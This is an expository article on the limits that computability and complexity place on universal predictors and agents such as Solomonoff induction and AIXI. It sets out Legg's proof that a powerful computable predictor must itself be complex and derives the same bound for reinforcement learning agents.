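# Computability and Complexity Limits on Universal Agents Such as AIXI

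## What are universal predictors and universal agents?

A universal predictor is a method that can predict how any sequence generated by a computer program will continue. A universal agent chooses actions, aiming for high reward in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which environment it is in. Ray Solomonoff developed the standard universal predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. In the late 1990s, Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory to define an agent he named AIXI. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, treats AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine. Solomonoff induction and AIXI both assume unlimited computation, so no real computer can run either exactly.

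### Programs and complexity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules, an unlimited tape, and a head that reads and writes symbols. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can take a description of any other Turing machine as part of their input and simulate that machine step by step. An ordinary computer would be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The theory uses one fixed universal machine, U, as its reference machine, and programs for U are strings of bits.

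The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p. In his lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter contrasts a string of one million ones with a random string. A short loop prints the ones, and the number one million takes only 20 bits to write down, so K is tiny. For a million coin flips, the shortest program almost always has to contain the flips themselves, so K is close to a million. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can have a complexity below n − 10.

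K depends on the choice of U, since a language with a built-in command for some long string gives that string a short program. But this dependence is bounded. If V is another universal machine, putting an interpreter for V in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a program for x that runs on U. So K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Results about K therefore hold "up to a constant", meaning a fixed number of bits that depends on the machines and not on the objects compared. This constant can be large. Hutter suggests counting a system as natural if its interpreter takes fewer than about 100,000 bits. An error of that size is tolerable for a string of many millions of bits, but it makes the value of K for a single 50-bit string almost meaningless on its own.

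No program computes Kolmogorov complexity, K. If one did, a slightly longer program could take a number m, search through the integers and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. With m written into it, that program would be roughly 2 log m bits long plus a constant, which is far less than m when m is large. It would therefore describe the printed integer in fewer than m bits, which contradicts the integer's complexity being at least m.

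### Solomonoff's predictor

Now feed U with coin flips in place of a written program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

This is the Solomonoff prior, M. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because one more coin flip has to match. After the data x, the predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Every program that has reproduced the data so far stays in the sum, and the short ones contribute the most.

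The prior is valuable because it bounds the number of prediction errors, and the proof is short for sequences without randomness. Suppose the shortest program that generates a sequence has K bits, so that K is the sequence's complexity, and the predictor always chooses the more probable next bit. The program contributes 2^(−K) to M(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K). Each wrong prediction at least halves M, because the bit that occurred was no more probable than the one predicted. Since M starts at no more than 1, more than K errors would push it below 2^(−K). The predictor therefore makes at most K errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states this bound. For example, the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors on an infinite sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program.

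Hutter makes much the same argument using logarithms and concludes that the probability M assigns to the correct next symbol tends to 1. For example, given enough digits of π, Solomonoff induction predicts the following digits correctly with high probability, even though the digits look random.

A similar bound holds for sequences that involve chance. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over sequences. The error at each step is the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit, averaged over the sequences μ can produce. According to Legg, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these errors add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) over all time. (Legg's version uses a mixture of distributions that agrees with M up to a constant factor.) For a distribution of complexity 1,000, the total is at most about 347. This gives a loose but finite bound of 35,000 on the expected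 number of steps on which the gap exceeds 0.1. The key step in the proof is dominance, which means that the mixture gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.

Under this bound, the errors can still fall anywhere in the sequence, and an observer can never be sure that the last one has passed.

### Agents, environments and AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on the sequence it predicts. Legg uses chess to show why this setting is too narrow for intelligence. A player has to predict the opponent's moves, but even a player who knew the opponent's strategy in detail would have to find moves that beat it, which might take considerable effort.

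In each cycle t of the formal model, the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the latest action and the entire history before it. An agent, or policy, is a rule that chooses the next action from the entire history. Leike points out that most of the literature on reinforcement learning, the field that studies such agents, makes the far stronger assumption that only the latest state and action matter.

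One of Legg's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads will show, and a correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the landed coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, the player does better by counting heads over many rounds and adjusting the guess.

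"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because it doesn't specify when the reward should arrive. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 for 90 cycles while it learns, then earns 1 per cycle forever. After 100 cycles the first agent has earned 50 and the second 19, but after 1,000 cycles the totals are 500 and 919. To settle such cases, theorists multiply the reward in cycle t by a discount factor γₜ and require the factors to have a finite sum. If each factor is a fixed fraction of the one before, the second agent has the higher discounted total when that fraction exceeds about 0.991.

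If the agent's designer knew the environment μ, the best action would follow from a search through all possible futures. AIXI is what results from putting a Solomonoff-style mixture in the place of the unknown μ. Write eₜ for the observation and reward of cycle t together, and h for the history so far. The mixture over environments ν is

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

and AIXI's action in cycle t is

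aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

as the horizon m grows without limit. The symbol in round brackets after argmax, max or Σ is the thing it ranges over.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor, ξ, is the probability of a particular run of future observations and rewards, given the history h and a planned run of actions. It is a weighted average of the probabilities under all the environments in the mixture, which include every computable one. An environment ν of complexity K(ν) starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), and conditioning on h shifts weight towards the environments under which the history was more probable. An environment under which the history had probability zero has its weight reduced to zero.

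The term in square brackets is the discounted reward from a given future. In the alternating sums and maxima to its left, each Σ averages over the environment's possible responses, and each max picks the best action at that point, assuming the agent will keep choosing well. A chess program searches a tree in the same way, with the opponent's replies in place of the averages. The argmax returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, adds the response to h and repeats the calculation.

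With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking ahead ten cycles means searching 4^10 branches, a little over a million. A search this large takes a lot of computation, but Hutter notes that the best action can in principle be computed when the environment is known and computable and the horizon and the sets of actions and responses are finite. AIXI is incomputable because the environment is unknown, so its search has to use ξ, which no program can compute.

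### Legg–Hutter intelligence

The same ingredients give a score for agents. Legg starts from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The cap on total reward makes the discount factors unnecessary. (In his lectures Hutter sums over a somewhat wider class, the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.) A version of AIXI adapted to the capped environments has the highest possible score by construction.

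Adding ten bits to an environment's shortest description cuts its weight in the score to about a thousandth, so simple environments dominate. Legg accepts the odd consequence that an agent able to learn only the sequences 0000… and 1111… scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scores lower because it plays only chess, and the rules of chess take many more bits to describe than those sequences.

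Both Υ and AIXI depend on the reference machine through K. This dependence does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor, since changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant. Legg expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents too, provided the machines are simple. But Leike shows that some reference machines make AIXI misbehave drastically. He concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

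### Three grades of computability

Some incomputable problems are much harder than others, and this matters for predictors and agents. A quantity is computable if some program halts with the right answer or, for a real number, with an approximation to any requested precision.

A quantity is limit computable if some program keeps outputting revised answers that converge on the correct one, with no signal when the revisions are over. For example, a program can compute in the limit whether another program halts by running it, answering "no" while it runs, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once, but someone who sees "no" never learns whether it is final. K(x) is also limit computable. We can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has produced x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when,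 because a shorter program may still be running. M(x) can be approximated from below in the same way, with the estimate rising as more programs are found to print x.

Some quantities fall outside both grades. A textbook example is whether a program halts on all of its infinitely many possible inputs. No procedure that keeps revising its answer settles on the right one for every program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", which would make it limit computable. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit computable, but that for any margin ε, there are limit computable agents whose expected reward is within ε of AIXI's.

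Solomonoff induction and AIXI can each be defined in a line or two, but neither can be run. By 2008 there had been several attempts to turn them into practical algorithms, and Legg judged the results "a mere shadow" of the theory. He asked whether researchers had not yet found the right conversion or whether more fundamental limits prevented one. He had already proved in 2006 that such limits exist for predictors, and in the thesis he claimed that they carry over to agents. The remaining questions are what any runnable substitute must give up, and whether the loss is the same for an agent as for a predictor.

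## How complex must a powerful computable predictor be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program could come close to Solomonoff's incomputable predictor. He proved that a program able to learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity.

Under his definitions, a computable predictor is a program that takes the bits so far, always halts, and outputs one bit as its prediction of the next. It can use any amount of time and memory. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, even if the last one comes after a billion steps. Practical predictors work under tighter constraints, so any limit that holds under these definitions also applies to them.

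### What short predictors can learn

Every computable sequence ω has a predictor that is hardly more complex than ω itself. Let q be the shortest program that generates ω. After receiving k bits, the predictor runs q until q has written k + 1 bits, then outputs the last one, which is always correct. The predictor is longer than q only by the instructions for counting and running, which are the same for every sequence, so its complexity is at most K(ω) plus a constant. But it learns nothing from the data, because it has the sequence built in and would give the same outputs whatever bits it received.

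A predictor can also be far simpler than the sequences it learns. For example, the program that always outputs 0 is tiny, but it learns any sequence that is all zeros from some point on. One such sequence starts with a million coin flips and has a complexity of about a million bits. The program makes about half a million errors on the flips and none afterwards.

That example looks like a cheat because all the complexity is in the opening stretch. Legg's thesis gives a better one, a single short predictor that works for every sequence that eventually repeats. It goes through pairs of numbers (a, b) in a fixed order: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and so on. For each pair, it checks whether the bits so far consist of an opening string of length a followed by a block of length b that keeps repeating. At the first match, it predicts that the repetition will continue. If no pair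 has matched by the time a + b exceeds the number of bits received, it outputs a fixed bit.

Suppose the sequence has an opening of length 5 and a block of length 40. The predictor eventually stops making errors, because only finitely many pairs come before (5, 40) in the order. Each of them either fits the whole sequence and causes no errors, or fails at some point and never matches again.

Now let the repeating block be a million coin flips. However much of the beginning we cut off, the rest of the sequence still has a complexity of nearly a million bits, because a program that generates the rest could also print the block, given the block's length and starting point. A short predictor can still learn the sequence because it can read the million bits from the data.

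Legg notes that more elaborate predictors of the same kind can learn every primitive recursive sequence, that is, every sequence a program can generate using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before the loop starts. This raises the question of whether the class can be widened to include all computable sequences.

### The diagonal sequence

No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, because each one has a computable sequence on which it errs at every step. For a predictor p, this is called the diagonal sequence of p. Its first bit is the opposite of p's output on the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of p's output on all the bits before it, so we can compute the sequence by running p.

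Take the predictor that outputs whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

| Step | Bits so far | Predictor's output | Next bit of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

After six steps the sequence is 101010 and the predictor has made six errors. The counts of ones and zeros are always equal after an even number of bits, and the ones lead by one after an odd number.

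The sequence that defeats this predictor is very simple. Legg's predictor for repeating sequences, with 0 as its fixed bit, gets only the first and third bits wrong. Legg's predictor also has a diagonal sequence, which can never start repeating forever because the predictor learns every sequence that does.

The diagonal sequence is never much more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only the shortest program for p and a fixed loop that runs p, flips the output and appends the result. So K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where the constant c is the length of the loop and doesn't depend on p. The later results all depend on this lemma.

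The loop works only if p always halts, because the sequence would stop at the first string on which p hung. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem because no program computes its predictions. No program can therefore generate its diagonal sequence, and its error bound doesn't apply to that sequence because it covers only computable ones.

Tossing coins can raise a predictor from no correct predictions to about half, but it still makes infinitely many errors. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 with probability 0.7 at some step. A program can estimate that probability by simulating the predictor, and then make the next bit a 0, so that the predictor is right with probability 0.3. The predictor does best by giving both bits equal probability, which gives it an even chance of being right at each step. The program's estimates are never exact, but the program can keep the error to at most 1/2 at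 the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. In total, these errors add at most one expected correct prediction to what a fair coin would get. Legg considers only deterministic predictors from this point on, because randomness complicates the proofs without removing the obstacle.

### Putnam, Oakes and Dawid

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used this construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam took such a definition to be a design for a universal learning machine. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) presents the argument as a conflict between two demands. The first is that if a computable pattern is the true one, the probability of its next instance should rise above one half after enough confirming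 cases and stay there. The second is that the probabilities should be computable. But if they are, a program can work out at each step which outcome has a probability above one half and choose the other. The resulting pattern is computable, yet its next instance never gets a probability above one half.

Carnap replied that he cared only about laws of finite span, under which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it. Carnap's restriction removes the difficulty, at least for deterministic laws. If each bit depends only on the previous ten, the sequence must start repeating once any run of ten bits recurs. Legg's short predictor learns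 all such sequences.

Putnam believed that scientists had a method that escaped his argument. They consider hypotheses as people propose them, and accept the earliest one that the data haven't refuted. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will settle on it and stay with it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, finds that this only moves the problem to the source of the hypotheses, which lies outside the method. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some that fail to give a prediction. A program that lists only hypotheses that always give predictions therefore omits some computable pattern, and if the source is incomputable, the method as a whole is too. A Bayesian learner, which spreads its initial belief over a list of hypotheses, has the same limitation.

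Sterkenburg also asks whether Solomonoff's approach escapes the diagonal argument. The Solomonoff prior M belongs to the class of probability assignments that a program can approximate from below. Unlike the class of computable assignments, this class has members, such as M, that dominate all the others, and the diagonal argument does not apply to it. He finds this strategy promising but concludes that it fails, because a predictor uses conditional probabilities. The ratio M(x1)/M(x) can rise or fall as a program finds more contributions to its numerator and denominator, so it is only limit computable. The diagonal argument does apply to limit computable predictors, and it produces a limit computable sequence that Solomonoff's predictor never learns. The predictor is therefore universal for computable sequences, but no prediction method is universal for its own class.

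A similar argument appeared in statistics. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that every forecasting rule is miscalibrated for some possible sequence of weather. In his counterexample, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. For example, it might be 80% whenever the forecast is 30%. In a comment published with the paper, Philip Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

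According to Legg, Dawid also observed that a system for forecasting under a whole family of distributions must be more complex than a system built from any one of them. But Dawid didn't use a precise measure of complexity or ask how complex a sequence must be to defeat a forecaster. In a 1998 paper that Legg cites, V'yugin studied how easily a randomised procedure can produce such sequences. Legg's contribution was to measure the complexity of both predictors and sequences using K.

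### The complexity theorem

Since no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, Legg considers predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most n. The repeating-sequence predictor learns sequences far more complex than itself, so perhaps a short program could learn every sequence up to a large n.

It can't, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, and let ω′ be its diagonal sequence. The predictor p errs on ω′ at every step, so it doesn't learn ω′. Therefore ω′ isn't among the sequences of complexity at most n, which means that K(ω′) > n. But by the diagonal lemma, K(ω′) ≤ K(p) + c. Putting the two together,

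K(p) > n − c.

If the loop that runs p and flips its output takes 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity 10,000 must have complexity above 9,900. Coding p more compactly won't help, since K(p) is already the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

The theorem guarantees only that a short predictor will fail to learn at least one simple sequence. A short predictor can still learn many complex sequences, as the repeating-sequence predictor does. A predictor can also be complex but useless, such as one that always predicts the same million built-in random bits and then zeros.

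Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't change this. A program can produce the next bit of a predictor's diagonal sequence by running the predictor once and flipping the result, and the flip adds almost no time. So a predictor that is both short and fast fails on a sequence that a short, fast program can generate. Legg notes that the same reasoning applies to memory, and to any other measure of complexity that flipping one bit barely increases.

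*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents this theorem alongside the positive results for Bayesian learners. A learner that predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses has a guarantee much like Solomonoff's. If the true hypothesis is among them with initial weight w, the learner's total expected error is at most ln(1/w), measured in squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). For a weight of one in a million, this bound is less than 14. If the learner instead follows only the most probable hypothesis, the bound rises to 21/w, or 21 million for the same weight, although the actual error is often much smaller.

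All these guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list, and Bayesian learning can go badly wrong if it isn't. Listing every computable hypothesis would reduce this risk, but it would make the learner incomputable. By the complexity theorem, a computable learner that covers every deterministic hypothesis up to complexity n needs about n bits, including its list.

### A predictor that nearly matches the bound

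Is the true requirement much higher than n? Legg shows that it isn't, by describing a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that learns every sequence of complexity at most n. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

The obvious design for a predictor runs all programs of length up to n in parallel. Once some program has written k + 1 bits, the first k of which match the bits received, the predictor outputs bit k + 1 of that program's output. For any sequence of complexity at most n, its predictions are eventually all correct. Programs that write finitely many bits drop out once k is large enough, and programs that write a different infinite sequence drop out when they first disagree with the data. The design needs to store little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits, so it seems to violate the theorem by a wide margin.

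But the design never halts if the bits received don't match the output of any program of length up to n. The search can't rule out every program, because some keep running without having written enough bits, and there is no way to tell whether they ever will. A computable predictor must halt on every string, so this design isn't one. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the loop that builds the diagonal sequence hangs as soon as the search does.

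Legg's solution is to store one number, h, the number of programs of length up to n that generate infinite sequences. After receiving k bits, the predictor runs all programs of length up to n in parallel until h of them have each written at least k + 1 bits. At least h programs write forever, so this step always finishes and the predictor always halts. Among the h outputs, it finds those that begin with the bits received and predicts the next bit of the one whose program comes first in alphabetical order. If none match, it outputs a fixed bit.

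Suppose there were only five programs. A writes 0000…, B writes 0101… and C writes 00110011…, all forever. D writes 011 and then runs forever without writing anything more, and E never writes anything. Three programs write forever, so h is 3. After the bits 01, the predictor waits until three programs have written three bits. If D is faster than C, these may be A, B and D. Both B and D match the data, and the predictor follows B because it comes first. With a different ordering, it might have followed D and made an error. Once the predictor needs four or more bits from each program, D can no longer be among the three, so it waits for A, B and C. After the bits 0110, which match none of the programs, it waits until A, B and C have written five bits and then outputs its fixed bit. Without h, it would wait forever for D and E.

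The same thing happens for any n. Early on, programs that later stop writing can cause wrong predictions or take the right program's place among the first h. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that write forever can write k + 1 bits. They produce finitely many sequences, so after enough bits, any two that differ have already done so. From then on, every prediction is correct.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length up to n, so writing down h takes at most n + 1 bits. About 2 log(n + 1) more bits mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant for the rest of the program. A predictor that covers every sequence of complexity up to n therefore needs a complexity of at least n, but no more than about n + 2 log n, up to constants. Nearly all of those bits are used to make it halt, since a search that sometimes hangs needs only about log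 n bits.

A one-megabyte program has about 8 million bits, so the theorem allows a program of that size to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to nearly 8 million. But nobody could write it. Computing h for every n would require deciding which programs write forever, which is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on all its inputs and is beyond even limit computation. For each n, a program containing the correct value of h exists, but the proof gives no way to find that value. Legg also shows that beyond some n, no predictor can be proved to have this ability.

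### Sequences that no short program learns

The theorem applies to a predictor that must learn every sequence in a class. It does not settle whether each of those sequences has a short predictor of its own. The majority predictor fails on the sequence 101010…, for example, but another short program learns it easily.

To study this question, Legg introduces a second measure of a sequence's complexity, K̇(ω), which is the length of the shortest program that learns to predict ω, whereas K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. As with K, changing the reference machine changes K̇ by at most a constant. Legg remarks in his thesis that nobody appeared to have studied this measure before, although it is a natural one.

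K̇ never exceeds K by more than a constant, because a program that generates a sequence can serve as the core of a predictor for it. K̇ can also be far smaller than K. For a million coin flips repeated forever, K is about a million, but K̇ is at most the length of a short program that detects the repetition. Legg proves that K̇ can still be arbitrarily large. For every n there is a computable sequence with K̇ at least n and K at most about n + 2 log n, up to a constant.

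The proof applies the diagonal lemma to a single predictor that combines all the short ones. A program is a genuine predictor if it halts on every string, and only finitely many genuine predictors are shorter than n bits. The combined predictor stores their number, for the same reason that the earlier one stored h. After k bits, it runs all programs shorter than n bits on all strings of up to k bits, until the stored number of programs have halted on all of those strings. These programs are its candidates, and for large enough k they are exactly the genuine predictors shorter than n bits. It then outputs the prediction of the candidate with the fewest errors so far, breaking ties alphabetically.

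Let ω′ be the diagonal sequence of this combined predictor. The combined predictor is wrong at every step, so the candidate it follows is wrong too. Suppose there are seven candidates, and one of the genuine predictors learns ω′ with only ten errors in total. The leading candidate always has the fewest errors, so it would never have more than ten. But each step adds an error to the leader's count, so after at most 77 steps all seven counts would have passed ten, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number of candidates and any finite number of errors, so no predictor shorter than n bits learns ω′. The complexity of ω′ isn't much greater than n, because the combined predictor consists of a fixed program, one stored number of at most n bits, and the bits that mark where the number ends.

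More data cannot make up for too short a program when predicting ω′. A short predictor could learn the repeating coin flips because it could read the million bits it lacked from the sequence itself. But as Legg points out, the information it lacks about ω′ can never be learned by observing the sequence. Such sequences are also extremely slow to compute, since a single short program learns to predict every sequence whose bits can be computed reasonably quickly.

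## Does that complexity limit carry over to reinforcement learning agents?

Legg thought the limit did carry over to reinforcement learning agents. At the end of his 2006 paper, he extended the theorem to every problem that is equivalent to sequence prediction or depends on it, and gave reinforcement learning as an example. An agent must choose actions that will lead to reward, but it can't know for certain which ones will, so it has to predict which will. He concluded that very powerful computable reinforcement learners must be complex too. Legg opened chapter 5 of his thesis with the same claim: sequence prediction "lies at the heart of reinforcement learning", so the limits on predictors "will carry over to general computable agents". He closed the chapter with the 2006 passage, almost word for word, but added that the agent may predict "explicitly or implicitly".

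Neither text contains a proof that the limit applies to agents. All the theorems are about programs that output the next bit of a sequence, and "powerful" has an exact meaning only for those programs.

Legg argues that if an agent earns reward by predicting which actions will be rewarded, it contains a predictor, and a simple agent cannot contain a complex one. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard similarly argues that an agent can maximise its total reward only by learning to predict future rewards from past observations and rewards.

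To turn this into a theorem, one would have to find the predictor inside the agent's program, which might have no separate part for prediction. One would then have to show that this predictor can predict the next bit of every sequence up to some complexity, even though the agent may only ever have predicted its own rewards. It is also debatable whether an agent must predict to act well.

A second argument avoids these difficulties by considering only the agent's actions, not how it chooses them. Chapter 3 of Legg's thesis defines sequence prediction as a class of environments. In his example, the agent names successive digits of π and receives a reward of 1 for a correct digit and less for a wrong one, depending on how far off it is. Answering 3 when the digit is 5 gives a reward of 7/9. Hutter also lists sequence prediction among the classes of problems that AIXI covers, along with strategic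 games and function minimisation. An agent that does well in all environments must therefore do well in these, where its actions are predictions.

### A derivation through prediction tasks

Take a sequence ω with bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. In its prediction task, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In cycle t it sends an action aₜ. The environment then shows the bit xₜ and pays a reward of 1 if aₜ = xₜ and 0 otherwise. The agent's answers have no effect on later bits. (If total reward may not exceed 1, as in the definition of Legg–Hutter intelligence, a correct answer in cycle t can pay 2^(−t) instead. This changes only the constants below.)

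The task has the same complexity as the sequence, up to a constant. A program for the task needs only the shortest program for ω and a fixed routine that compares each action with the next bit, so the task's complexity is at most K(ω) + c₁. Conversely, a program can generate ω by running the task with action 0 in every cycle and printing the bits it returns.

A deterministic agent π whose actions are computed by a program that always halts can be used as a sequence predictor. The agent's complexity K(π) is the length of the shortest program that chooses the same actions. π takes a full history as input, but a predictor receives only the bits of the sequence, so it must recompute the actions and rewards. Running π on the empty history gives the first action a₁, and comparing a₁ with the first bit x₁ gives the first reward. The predictor then has the full history of cycle 1 and can run π again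 to get a₂, and so on. The last action it computes is its prediction of the next bit.

Hibbard uses the same step in a proof about a prediction game. His predictor needs its own past outputs, which it can recompute by rerunning itself on the earlier parts of its input.

For example, suppose an agent starts with 0, repeats its last action if that action earned a reward, and switches if it didn't. The bits so far are 0110.

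| Cycle | Agent's action | Bit shown | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | not yet shown | – |

The predictor outputs 0 for the fifth bit. From the second cycle on, the agent's action equals the previous bit, because the agent repeats correct answers and reverses wrong ones. In a prediction task, it therefore predicts that the last bit will repeat, even though its rule isn't defined in terms of prediction and uses only its rewards, not the bits.

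The derived predictor p always halts, because π does, and it makes exactly the errors that π makes in the task. It consists of π and a fixed loop, so K(p) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

Suppose π eventually succeeds on every prediction task of complexity up to n, meaning that it makes only finitely many errors on each. Every sequence of complexity up to n − c₁ has a task of complexity at most n, so p learns to predict all of those sequences. By Legg's theorem, K(p) > n − c₁ − c, where c is the length of the loop that generates a diagonal sequence. Therefore

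K(π) > n − c₁ − c₂ − c.

The limit carries over to deterministic agents, with a slightly larger constant. For example, if each of the three routines takes 100 bits, an agent that succeeds on every prediction task up to complexity 10,000 must have a complexity above 9,700.

π fails the task built from the diagonal sequence of p. For the agent in the table, that sequence is 101010…. The agent predicts 0 and sees a 1, then predicts 1 and sees a 0, and so on, so it never earns any reward. Since π gets every bit wrong, the bound holds even under a weak notion of success. A deterministic agent that predicts at least one bit correctly in every prediction task of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant.

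It matters that the diagonal sequence is fixed. Every agent facing the task sees the same bits, and one with the sequence built in would earn the full reward. By contrast, a much simpler environment, which takes only a few lines to describe, shows the opposite of whatever action the agent has just sent and gives no reward. No agent can earn anything there, so earning nothing doesn't indicate a weak agent.

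The version of the theorem that counts computing time also carries over. A program that generates the diagonal sequence can keep the history in memory, so it runs the agent only once for each new bit. A short, fast agent therefore fails on some task that a short, fast program can run.

### Agents that choose at random

Many learning agents explore by choosing some actions at random. Legg describes a simple one that keeps statistics on the rewards that followed each observation-action pair. When an observation recurs, the agent has a 0.9 probability of taking the action with the best record, and otherwise it takes a random action. In a prediction task, half of the random actions are wrong, so the agent errs in about one cycle in twenty forever, even on the sequence 0000… Requiring finitely many errors is therefore the wrong standard for this agent.

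The recomputation also breaks down, because the agent's past actions depend on coin tosses that a predictor has no access to. But a program can average over their possible outcomes. After ten bits, for example, there are 1,024 possible records of the agent's past actions, and the agent's rule gives the probability of each. From these, the program can calculate the overall probability that the next action is a 1. As with randomised predictors, it then makes the less probable action the next bit of the diagonal sequence, so the agent's expected number of correct answers in the first t cycles is at most t/2 + 1.

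A randomised agent therefore has complexity at least n, up to a constant, if its expected share of correct answers stays above one half by some fixed margin in the long run on every prediction task of complexity up to n. The complexity of a randomised agent is the length of the shortest program that computes its action probabilities. An agent that explores in a tenth of its cycles can meet the accuracy condition on the tasks it learns. An agent that stops making errors at some point with probability 0.6 can also meet it, because its expected share of correct answers ends up at 60% or more.

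*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) gives one response to the diagonal argument for predictors that output probabilities. Its method aims to predict about as well as the rules in one broad class, rather than every computable predictor.

The bound disappears at exactly one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin in every cycle can expect to get half the answers right on every prediction task, and its program is tiny. Hibbard notes that a truly random player wins half the rounds of his game against any opponent, but that an algorithm making pseudo-random choices loses to an opponent with a large enough advantage in computing power. Likewise, an agent that gets its "coin tosses" from a formula in its own program is deterministic, so there is a task in which it earns nothing.

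An agent can also toss a coin once and repeat its first action forever, which makes the two actions equally probable in every cycle. If the program that builds the diagonal sequence breaks ties with a 0, the sequence is 0000…, and the agent has an even chance of never making an error. A diagonal sequence keeps a randomised agent's average at one half or below, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does badly on every run.

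### Which agents the bound covers

The bound applies to agents that must succeed on every prediction task up to complexity n. A simple agent can still do well in a single complex environment. For example, a short agent that looks for repetition succeeds on the task built from a million coin flips repeated forever. Legg gives a more extreme example, an environment where actions and observations are related in complicated ways but the reward is always the maximum. An agent that does nothing is optimal there. He suggests that a problem's difficulty depends on the complexity of its simplest good solution, which can be very different from the complexity of the problem itself.

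Some individual tasks, such as those built from Legg's sequences that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, need a complex agent. If a deterministic agent much shorter than n bits succeeded on such a task, it could be turned into a predictor that is also shorter than n bits and learns the sequence, which is impossible.

These sequences are hard because their bits take so long to compute. In a game Hibbard describes, a short program can learn to predict an opponent that reacts to its guesses, provided the opponent's computing time is limited. The opponent, called the evader, sees all the predictor's earlier guesses before producing each bit, and tries to make the next guess wrong. For any computable limit on running time, such as 2^n steps for the first n bits, a single predictor eventually predicts every evader that keeps to the limit. It runs the short evader programs on the record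 of its own guesses, discards those whose output doesn't match the bits so far, and uses the first one left to predict the next bit. With a limit as simple as 2^n, this predictor is a short program, though it needs an enormous amount of computation.

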